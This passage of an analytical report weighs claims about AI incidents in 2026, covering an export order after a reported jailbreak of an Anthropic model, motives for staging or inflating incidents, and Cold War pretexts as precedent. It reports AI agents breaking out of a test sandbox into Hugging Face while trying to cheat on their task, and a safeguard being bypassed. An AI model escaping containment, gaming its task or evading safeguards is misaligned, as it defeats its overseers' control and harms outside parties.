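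Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

The second letter, dated 30 June, covered both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that a licence is "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed all three letters, announced the same day that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The withdrawal was complete by 30 June, although some later coverage called it partial, which describes only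 the first step.

Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the licence requirement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change", but did not define either condition.

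Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also causes Fable to refuse more harmless requests from programmers. Moussouris had warned that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the company's account partly supports her warning.

### Kessler's testimony

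Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of Commerce's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. He said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because these private letters, unlike licence applications, do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

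Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. He would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that officials had evaluated the risks of letting the model spread and acted on that evaluation. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was a job for CAISI, and that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models.

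Kessler's answer does not contradict the press report, since a phone call can prompt an inquiry whose outcome depends on an evaluation. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June and the letter arrived the next afternoon, so officials either had an assessment already, made one in about a day, or acted first and tested later. They may well have had one already. *The Washington Post* reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's call is therefore less likely to have created the government's fear, but it could have given officials an occasion to do something they already wanted to do.

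Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the voluntary process in the June executive order. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards across government. An order like this may be a sound response to one company's security flaw, but it also encourages every other company to cooperate, which gives officials a reason to want it even if the flaw is small.

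### The five questions applied

Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. The model produced the output, though people finished part of the work by hand. It acted under human direction, and officials never claimed otherwise. The allegation was that people could misuse a model, so the case is a poor precedent for claims about rogue AI.

The main dispute is over the fourth question, whether the danger was as serious as officials said. Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself, because it named the models it had tested and said what they could do, while the government published no comparison. But Anthropic's tests don't fully answer officials' concern about Mythos, which can find several unknown flaws and combine them into a complete attack. An official told Axios that other models did not reach that level. If one crude technique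 got past a safeguard, officials could reasonably worry that a better one would unlock the abilities the safeguard was meant to block. Nobody has shown that such a technique existed in June, and Anthropic said that testers had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That version has fewer safeguards by design and goes only to trusted organisations, so a way around Fable's safeguards is no reason to restrict it. The better explanation is a separate worry about who those organisations were. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The *Post* also reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected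 of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. If that is right, a narrower measure had already worked once, and Commerce needed a further reason to exclude every foreigner.

### The best case for each side

At most, the evidence supports a suspicion that officials exaggerated the threat. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone invented it. The Amazon report was real, and Anthropic itself had warned for months about what Mythos could do.

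The government can fairly say that it had to act quickly. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, and officials believed that foreign adversaries could repeat whatever American researchers had done. Publishing the technique would have helped them. Officials also say that tests by two agencies led to further fixes before the models returned. These are good reasons for keeping the method secret for a few days, but weaker reasons for withholding the findings, especially since Moussouris had described the method publicly by 15 June.

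Critics object that the government never published a reasoned finding, and that only Anthropic is known to have received such an order. The administration had already fought Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the choice of target invites suspicion. An unnamed source quoted by Kahn suggested that officials were annoyed because Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Lutnick's remark in September that "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), sounds more like a comment on the company's loyalty than on its safeguards. But OpenAI was under pressure too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, though a request is easier to refuse than an order backed by criminal penalties.

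The critics also suggest that Amazon, as an informant, may have had an interest in the outcome. But it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. The other companies that called deserve more attention, because outsiders cannot judge their interests without knowing who they were.

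### What an outsider would have needed to see

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. They asked for the evaluations behind the order, whether rival models had the same abilities, when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, and what would get the restriction lifted. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. Those questions, with a few additions, point to the evidence that would have let an outsider decide:

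- A dated summary of the government's tests, showing what it knew when it sent the letter.
- Results for Fable and its rivals on the same tasks, with the working details of the jailbreak removed.
- The factual basis for the claim about foreign military intelligence, or confirmation from members of Congress in both parties that they had seen it.
- A record of who contacted officials about the models, and what those callers stood to gain.
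- Test results from before and after Anthropic's changes, showing why a model that was too dangerous on 12 June was safe enough on 30 June.

Outsiders would have learned the most about the jailbreak from the comparison between models. Anthropic's main defence would have failed if Fable had done something its rivals could not. If the rivals had matched it, the government would have had to rely on the foreign-access claim.

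A lawsuit might have made some of this public. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). But the suit challenged Commerce's legal authority, which a court can examine without deciding how dangerous the model was. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

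## Who would gain from staging or inflating an AI incident, and who would lose

People who doubt a claim often look first for a motive, as critics of the Fable order did with Amazon. With AI incidents they will nearly always find one, because almost any incident helps somebody's budget, sales, share price or campaign. The table lists what eight kinds of actor might gain from a false or inflated claim. Nobody has shown that any such actor faked an AI incident.

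| Actor | Possible gain | Likeliest means | Cost if exposed | Kind of incident that suits it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Emergency powers; control of models and compute | Overstating a real attack, or ordering a secret one | Removal from office, prosecution | Exaggerated, or staged if the security services will cooperate |
| Military or security agency | Early access to models, bigger budgets, more secrecy | A classified assessment that outsiders cannot compare with anything | Inquiries; developers stop cooperating | Exaggerated |
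| Leading developer | Rules that burden rivals; a name for powerful models | Describing its own control failure as the model's feat | Lawsuits, investigations, lost customers | Exaggerated |
| Rival developer | Restrictions on a competitor | Breaking the competitor's safeguards and telling officials | Retaliation; the same rules for its own models | Provoked |
| Seller of defensive AI | Sales | Presenting an ordinary break-in as the work of an AI | Lost customers, fraud claims | Misattributed |
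| Testing contractor | More demand for tests | Building a test that invites bad behaviour, then leaving out the set-up | Loss of its clients | Provoked |
| Campaigner for a halt | Attention, donations, support for a ban | Publicising a real event without its qualifications | Loss of credibility | Exaggerated |
| Foreign state | Slower American developers; cover for its own hacking | Attacking a target and leaving traces of an AI agent | Sanctions, retaliation | Staged or misattributed |

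Exaggeration suits many of those who would gain because it takes little effort and is fairly safe. An actual incident leaves genuine evidence, and anyone caught overstating it can claim it was an honest mistake. Staging an attack is a serious crime, and it usually takes accomplices who may talk.

### Heads of government and security agencies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, studies in detail how a few people could use AI far more capable than today's to seize control of a state. Leaders might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them, developers might build systems secretly loyal to them, and a handful of people might keep the best tools for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

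The three researchers discuss pretexts only briefly, and none involves blaming an AI. In one of their scenarios, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new agency. He then uses his privileged access to carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attack is blamed on a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers.

In that story the leader already controls the AI when he fakes the attack. A leader who doesn't yet control it would have more reason to blame a runaway model, because the public would then expect action against whoever built the model. The energy minister's blackout is an example. But an honest minister might also ask for control of AI, and Forethought's researchers accept that centralising AI development could reduce racing between companies and improve security, though they would avoid it unless other risks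 made it necessary.

They also suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if the chance arose. If so, a leader is more likely to exploit a real AI incident than to stage one, and investigators should spend most of their effort checking an incident's scale and cause. Staging may get easier, however. It currently takes technicians to open the breakers and someone to forge the transcript, and any of them could refuse or go to a journalist. Forethought's researchers argue that people's reluctance to obey illegal orders has been a crucial check on power, and that a leader could remove it by giving the work to AI systems. A leader could do the same with the work of faking an attack.

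A security agency hardly needs to stage an attack, since a secret assessment that a model is dangerous may get it what it wants. Even honest officials have a reason to overstate threats, because they can expect a public inquiry if they miss an attack but may face few consequences for a false alarm, especially if the evidence stays classified. The National Security Agency's reported push for controls before Fable's release could have come from ambition or ordinary caution, and outsiders can't tell which from the push alone.

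### The charge that OpenAI and Anthropic oversold their incidents

The most prominent accusation of 2026, as Townhall puts it, is that the big AI developers overstate the danger of their own models so that Washington will impose rules only they can afford. These rules would crush smaller rivals and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A company that had followed the rules could also blame the government in court when something went wrong. RedState quotes a *New York Post* story that gives the companies' upcoming sale of shares to the public as another motive.

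AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that AI executives' talk about the end of civilisation also benefits the industry by drawing attention away from the harm its products do now. By contrast, most industries accused of doing harm ask for more research, and even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

AI companies do have financial and political motives. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was preparing a share sale at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion, though its timetable had slipped towards 2027. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

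The evidence that the companies acted on these motives is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Townhall and RedState quote the same two entrepreneurs, partly in the same words, so the two articles count as roughly one piece of evidence. Akhil Verghese, who founded the software company Krazimo, said the July break-in was no rebellion, because the models were only trying to get the best possible result on a test. That is fair, but OpenAI had said much the same. Klonick summarises the company's account as saying that its models were trying to cheat on their task and that it had lowered their safeguards beforehand. A company that wanted the public to believe its models had rebelled would probably have left those facts out.

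Abhi Kumar, co-founder of Voice AI, said nobody was watching the agents while they ran. But Townhall reports in the same article that OpenAI's engineers saw what was happening and let the test continue. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and both allege carelessness rather than exaggeration. Verghese and Kumar also have an interest, because they run AI companies that might have to pay to comply with new rules.

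Whether an incident helps a large developer shut out its rivals depends on the rule that follows. The AI Kill Switch Act, with its $500 million revenue test, would burden large developers but not start-ups. Requiring a licence for every model, or banning downloadable ones, would shut out smaller rivals, as critics fear. Anyone who accuses a company of using an incident this way should therefore be able to say which rule the company asked for and whom it would exclude.

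Klonick points out that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for regulation in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By September both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were calling for federal intervention. When an interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand control of Anthropic's AI to the government, he said he would, "To the right combination of governments", according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). He added that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Handing control to several governments would be a strange aim for someone seeking a monopoly, but it is easy to offer while no such combination exists.

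Klonick's own criticism is milder and better supported. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that a warning about the product also advertises it. On her reading, OpenAI described models capable and persistent enough to break out, rather than a badly built sandbox, and then brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted customers the same models for defence.

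Her explanation doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the intrusion and suspected a frontier developer, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret. But it could still choose how to describe the incident, and a company making that choice has a motive to exaggerate even if it did nothing to cause the incident.

Still, how boastful OpenAI's statement sounds is partly a matter of taste, and many specialists were not impressed. If it was an advertisement, it put off some of the customers it was meant to attract. Among the specialists Klonick cites, Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, said that OpenAI had failed to contain its models after switching off their safeguards. Jake Williams, of IANS Research, asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

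### What the incidents cost the companies

The companies' defenders can point to serious setbacks. *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a post on the partisan blog Freedom Bunker, reports that OpenAI said in late September that it had paused training, testing and other tool-using work with its most capable models while it checked its fixes. A few days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The Blaze reports that Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an inquiry into the July break-in, called OpenAI "reckless" and given it until 1 October to hand over documents.

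The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it is a poor example of harm caused by the disclosure.

The companies don't seem to have enjoyed the attention. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the developers as "in full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that his warning about human extinction was "not a marketing stunt" and that he had heard senior people express the same fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, their general alarm is sincere, but they could still exaggerate an incident, perhaps more easily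 than people without that fear, because a frightening incident seems to confirm what they already believe.

These losses are a strong argument that OpenAI did not stage the incident, because it would have had to commit a crime against another company shortly before a share sale, in return for benefits it could not predict. The losses are a weaker argument against exaggeration, because most of them resulted from the break-in itself and would have happened however OpenAI described it.

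Some of the costs were also temporary. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported in early September, before OpenAI's later pause, that both companies said they had halted development over safety concerns and that both had resumed after adding safeguards. A 1% rise in the value of a $2 trillion company is worth $20 billion to shareholders, which could cover the cost of a long pause.

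But nobody has shown that frightening incidents make investors pay more. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale gave nearly a third of its length to existential risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so those pages aren't necessarily boasting. A developer probably gains from describing an incident in flattering terms once it can't be hidden, but would be foolish to stage one.

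### Planning for the politics after a disaster

Developers would have much more to fear from an incident that did serious damage. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately thinking through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with agents escaping from a test or a criminal misusing an already available model. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

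The planners assumed that Democrats would come out of the midterms stronger and move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles, including divisions among Democrats, an economy that depends on building data centres, and models that people have already downloaded. They mainly work to educate members of Congress. Executives told themselves that regulation could not pass yet, but they wanted to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a first catastrophe.

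OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the Axios account relies on unnamed sources.

Planning for a disaster is prudent and doesn't suggest that anyone intends to cause one. If anything, the report makes developers unlikely suspects in a staged blackout, since they expect the public to turn on them. But the report does suggest that companies will have proposals ready before anyone knows what happened. Freedom Bunker reasonably observes that an escape from a test and the misuse of a public model would call for different measures. A legislator who is offered a bill in the first week after an incident should ask who wrote it, when, and for which kind of event.

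People can inflate a claim when they retell it, even while complaining about hype. PJ Media summarised the Axios report by saying that industry leaders all agree a major rogue-AI incident is inevitable. Axios had attributed that belief to many top researchers and executives, and OpenAI had denied treating its scenarios as inevitable. The PJ Media article then warned of politicians "hyping any example of AI going rogue".

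### Rivals, security firms and testing contractors

A developer can hurt a competitor by reporting a real flaw in its model. It can buy access to the model, find a way around the safeguards and tell officials. Amazon's report on Fable, for instance, described a real flaw. Forethought's researchers list lobbying for restrictions on competitors, and even sabotage, among the ways a leading developer could extend its lead. A developer that tries this risks officials applying the same test to its own models.

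Developers also use each other's incidents in policy arguments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (August 2026) reported that they disagree over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. A break-in by one company's models helps those who favour containment make their case.

Security firms sell protection against AI-assisted crime and supply much of the public evidence about it. CrowdStrike, for example, reported that a hacker from China had allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and had asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Even if every detail is right, a person committed this crime with AI tools, and a retelling that left out the person would turn it into a rogue-AI story. Freedom Bunker notes that AI companies also have a commercial interest in the idea that only AI can stop rogue AI.

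But sellers don't always exaggerate. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

Testing contractors could most easily provoke an incident, since they build the environments in which models misbehave. Freedom Bunker traces incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google models to tests run with one contractor, the Israeli company Irregular. It says the test environments were connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. The post adds that some sceptics doubt these were accidents, but it offers no evidence of intent. A faulty set-up shared by several clients would explain the repeated incidents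 equally well, and a company paid to keep dangerous models contained has a lot to lose from such a story.

Irregular told all four developers about the incidents in late July, according to Freedom Bunker, but the developers disclosed them one by one over seven weeks. This made one contractor's mistake look like a wave of breakouts. An official who cites a wave of incidents as grounds for taking control of AI should have to say how many separate causes the incidents had.

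### Campaigners and foreign states

Campaigners for a halt rarely have access to the models involved, so they mostly depend on incidents that others disclose. Klonick reports that after the July break-in, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligence. A warning can also draw attention without any new incident. Coxon's received 142 million views on X in about a day and a half, according to Axios.

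A campaign relies almost entirely on its credibility, so being caught staging or inflating an incident would hurt it more than it would hurt a company with products to sell.

A foreign government could gain by disguising a cyberattack as an AI incident. Suppose its hackers use an ordinary paid account with an American AI model to break into an American power company. The logs would show a real AI agent carrying out the attack. If investigators concluded that the agent had acted alone, the hackers would escape blame, and the US government might suspend a leading American AI developer, giving the foreign government an advantage.

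### People who gain from calling a real incident fake

A developer facing lawsuits has a reason to deny that its model did anything unusual. So does anyone whose income would fall if AI development slowed. RedState reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says existing laws and safeguards are enough. He may be right, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if development paused.

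CNBC (2026) found that the two biggest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million by July 2026 and had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress. Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-AI committee Leading the Future, planned to spend millions advertising for federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Such spending means that someone may be paying to promote doubt about an incident, as well as alarm about it, though it does not show that anyone is denying real incidents.

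Some commentators predict a staged attack. Mike Adams, writing for the website Natural News, expects a "staged AI false-flag cyberattack" on the banks or the power grid, which the attackers would blame on an AI. He thinks an "AI Patriot Act" requiring licences for models will follow. He cites no document, witness or technical trace of such a plan, and relies on comparisons with the laws passed after the September 2001 attacks and with the Covid pandemic. He also promotes his own AI products in the article.

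Adams argues that there is no such thing as rogue AI because every incident traces back to a person's instructions. But even an agent that does what it was forbidden to do has been given instructions by someone, so this test could never identify a rogue system. His prediction of a staged attack has a similar flaw. If a model really did disable a power grid, people who believed him would think the attack was staged, and would probably think the investigators were part of the conspiracy.

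### What a motive can tell an investigator

Honest and dishonest claimants usually both have something to gain, so finding a motive does little to tell them apart. Suppose that one in ten claims of a dramatic AI incident is false, and that 95% of people making false claims and 90% of those making true ones have a motive. Learning that a claimant has a motive then raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 10.5%.

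Suppose instead that half of the false claimants refuse to show their records to any outsider, compared with one in twenty of the honest ones. A refusal would then raise the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 53%. These figures are invented, and honest officials with real secrets probably refuse more often, but the example shows why access to the records matters much more than a list of people who benefit.

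A motive is still useful for deciding what to check first. If a minister blames a blackout on a model, investigators should first establish that a model was involved. If a developer announces an astonishing feat by its own model, they should find out how much the set-up helped. If a critic calls an incident fake, they should ask whether the critic denies the event or only objects to the word "rogue". A strong motive justifies checking a claim more carefully, but it doesn't prove the claim true or false, because nearly every claimant has one.

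## What the Gulf of Tonkin and Operation Northwoods show about pretexts

People who suspect a government of inventing a reason to act often cite two American episodes from the early 1960s together, though the two worked quite differently. In the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, sailors who were expecting an attack reported one that had not happened, and officials kept defending the report after they had good reason to doubt it. Operation Northwoods was a March 1962 proposal by the country's top military officers to fake attacks, which their civilian superiors did not adopt. An investigator who looks only for a plot would miss a mistake like Tonkin, which helped to start a war.

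### The real attack of 2 August

On the afternoon of 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in international waters. The only damage to the ship was a single bullet hole. *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* (Prados, 2004) lists physical evidence of the attack, including photographs of the boats and a dud shell that an American admiral kept as a souvenir.

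The government's account of this real attack was misleading. Officials said that the North Vietnamese had fired first and without provocation. Robert Hanyok, then a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), found in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the *Maddox* had fired first, with three warning rounds. The ship was there to collect North Vietnamese signals, and commandos working under an American programme had attacked nearby islands less than three days earlier.

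Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson privately on 3 August that those raids had a bearing on the attack. Three days later, according to Prados, he told senators that the navy had played no part in any such raids and knew of none. But Hanyok concluded that officials in Washington had not expected the North Vietnamese to connect the raids with the destroyer, so they probably were not trying to provoke the attack.

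### What the ships detected on 4 August

Two nights later the *Maddox* was back in the gulf with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. An American listening post warned that the North Vietnamese might attack that night, and about three hours later both ships opened fire on what their crews took to be torpedo boats. The *Turner Joy* alone fired more than 300 rounds.

Hanyok's study shows how weak the technical evidence was. Radar contacts appeared from all directions, lasted for a few sweeps and vanished. The most important one seemed to turn away at 6,200 yards, and officers on the *Maddox* decided it had just launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese crews normally fired from less than 1,000 yards. The destroyers then swerved to escape, and the *Maddox*'s sonar picked up what sounded like one torpedo after another. Officers eventually worked out that they were hearing their own propellers,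 reflected off the rudders. The *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes at all.

A few sailors thought they had seen a torpedo's wake or a searchlight. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes clearly but found no boats.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, reported his doubts within about an hour. In a message sent at 1:27 p.m. Washington time, he blamed "freak weather effects" and "over-eager" sonar operators for many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He did not deny that there had been an attack, and in another message he said there may have been an attempted ambush at the beginning.

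Johnson approved air strikes on North Vietnam within three hours of the end of the shooting, but McNamara held them back for confirmation. Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), a reply to a critic inside the NSA, describes how McNamara and Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander, discussed at around 4 p.m. whether there had been an attack at all. About ninety minutes later Sharp called back to say he was satisfied. He had seen a new NSA translation of a North Vietnamese message and told a colleague that it "pins it down better than anything so far". The planes took off about eleven hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

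### How "comrades" became "ships"

In the translation that persuaded Sharp, a North Vietnamese commander appeared to report that "we sacrificed two ships". The navy station in the Philippines that intercepted the message had translated the same words as "two comrades". The Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat" are very different, and nobody has explained the change. Hanyok found that NSA staff had also combined two separate messages, so the result read like a report on the night's battle.

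The timing was also wrong, because the North Vietnamese had logged the message for sending about an hour after the Americans opened fire. They needed time to write it, encode it by hand and relay it, so somebody must have composed it at about the moment the shooting began, or earlier. It probably described the casualties of 2 August. But the translation left out the logged time, so readers in Washington knew only when NSA had issued the translation, well after the battle. McNamara and the military chiefs had five reasons for concluding that an attack had occurred, and two of them came from this document.

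The warning earlier that evening had a similar flaw. A Marine unit in South Vietnam had intercepted part of an order to prepare for "military operations", a phrase that in Vietnamese can also mean a journey. The order named no target, and the Marines added that it was the destroyers. The navy station read the same text as an instruction to refuel a damaged boat, but it sent its version at a lower priority, and that version went out about two hours after the firing had stopped. Almost as the destroyers opened fire, the Marines' post reported that the torpedo boats named in its warning were about to be towed.

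NSA analysts answered that boats from another base must have carried out the attack. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have had to travel 58% faster than their top speed.

His best argument is that American listeners picked up no attack orders and no radar signals from attacking boats on 4 August. On 2 August, the same listeners had heard North Vietnamese stations tracking the *Maddox* and ordering boats to attack it. Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, objected in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005) that the lack of such messages cannot prove that no attack took place. That is right, but the first battle had shown what the listeners could expect to hear, and Giles accepted that the second attack never happened.

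### From error to official certainty

On the morning of 5 August, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told White House staff that there was less evidence of the second attack than the day before, but still said it had happened. According to Prados, Bundy also welcomed events as grounds for a resolution the administration had wanted for some time. Another official had drafted a similar resolution in June.

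NSA's reports grew more confident while the evidence got weaker. On 6 August the agency told officials that North Vietnamese messages showed "irrefutably" that the boats had fought the destroyers. It cited an intercept that supposedly read "Khoai had met the enemy", but the field station had translated the original as an instruction about what to do when the boats met the enemy. NSA did not ask its stations for all their intercepts until the next day.

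Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution that same day, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. It allowed Johnson to take "all necessary steps" in the region, according to AP's *US govt skewed intelligence to enter Vietnam War* (2005). Congress did not repeal it until January 1971.

In October 1964 NSA completed an internal chronology of the Gulf of Tonkin events. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed second attack, and the chronology included six of them, all of which suggested North Vietnamese aggression. NSA used this chronology to answer congressional investigators in 1968 and 1975, without offering them the other 53 reports.

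Giles denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He said the chronology was meant only for internal use and the individual reports had gone to the CIA and the military at the time. He also pointed out that the doubt over "comrades" had reached Johnson. These points count against the idea that NSA hid everything from the White House, but they don't explain the altered sentence about Khoai or why investigators received such a one-sided selection. Hanyok did not allege a conspiracy. He found no forged messages or written plan, and he thought the staff sincerely believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it.

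### Forty-one years of disclosure

Hanyok published his study in 2001 in a journal that only people with security clearance could read. Senior NSA officials tried to block its release, according to *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) from the National Security Archive, a research institute unconnected to the agency. A *New York Times* report, which History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reproduces, then revealed the finding's existence. The two releases that followed totaled nearly 200 documents, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), and NSA's *Gulf of Tonkin* (2005) gives their dates.

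| Date | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| Within weeks, 1964 | The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the second attack |
| February 1968 | McNamara told a Senate hearing that the intercepts came from an "unimpeachable source", but refused to leave copies; many senators remained sceptical |
| 1969 | Joseph Goulden published the first major critical book |
| July 1984 | A former CIA deputy director, Ray Cline, told *U.S. News & World Report* that the times in the intercepts did not fit a second attack |
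| 1996 | Edwin Moïse published a history using Vietnamese sources and a few heavily censored NSA reports |
| August 2004 | Prados published summaries of the intercepts, which the government had declassified the year before |
| October 2005 | *The New York Times* reported that NSA was keeping Hanyok's finding secret |
| November 2005 and May 2006 | NSA released Hanyok's study and the underlying documents |

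Herrick's doubts reached Washington the same day, while the public waited 41 years for the records that settled the question.

### The Northwoods memorandum

Operation Northwoods was a proposal to create incidents deliberately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), a top-secret memorandum to McNamara dated 13 March. The head of operations of the Cuba Project, the secret American campaign against Fidel Castro's government, had asked them for "pretexts".

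In Operation Northwoods, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested faking a Cuban terror campaign in Miami, other Florida cities and Washington, according to the National Security Archive's summary. They also suggested sinking a boatload of Cuban refugees ("real or simulated"), faking a Cuban attack on a civilian airliner, and blowing up an American ship in Cuban waters and blaming Cuba. They wanted to put the United States in the position of, in their words, "suffering justifiable grievances". They said the approach would work only while they could be reasonably sure that an invasion would not draw in the Soviet Union.

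General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the memorandum. The other chiefs also approved it in writing, according to *Operation Northwoods* (2007), an introduction to the text on the activist website Libcom.

Three days later, Lemnitzer told President Kennedy at a meeting that the military had plans for "creating plausible pretexts to use force". Kennedy replied bluntly that they were not discussing the use of military force, according to a record of the meeting quoted in the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Operation Northwoods*. He rejected the idea, but the exchange does not show that he had read the memorandum. No known record suggests that anyone carried out the proposals.

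The Northwoods papers stayed secret for 35 years. The board that Congress set up to release records about Kennedy's assassination finished reviewing the file in October 1997, according to the cover sheet of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Northwoods* file (1962). The Mary Ferrell Foundation notes that only one copy has turned up, though several must have existed.

Northwoods shows that senior officials in a democracy have considered staging an attack. It also shows civilian control working, since the officers needed permission and didn't get it. It is a poor precedent for claiming that a particular incident was staged, because none of the incidents it proposed was carried out.

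### What carries over to AI

Very few people could read the Tonkin evidence, and small choices by those who could had large effects. The same may well be true of an agent's transcript. Suppose the agent in the energy minister's blackout wrote that it would "isolate the substation". A computer security specialist might take this to mean disconnecting the substation from the network, while an electrical engineer might take it to mean cutting off the power. An adviser to the minister who chose the second meaning could make a sensible precaution look like an attack on the grid without intending to deceive anyone.

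In 1964 the NSA held nearly all the intercepts and chose which ones investigators saw. After an AI incident, the developer usually holds the transcripts at first, and a government that classifies them may then control who sees them. Either could do what the NSA did with its chronology and create a false account by releasing only some of the genuine records.

Officials may also have to act before anyone has finished checking. McNamara deserves some credit for waiting, but he stopped once a single document removed his doubts, and the work of gathering all the intercepts began after the bombing. A Commerce Department letter or a shutdown order can take effect just as fast. A government can at least lift such an order if the claim proves false, but it cannot undo an air strike.

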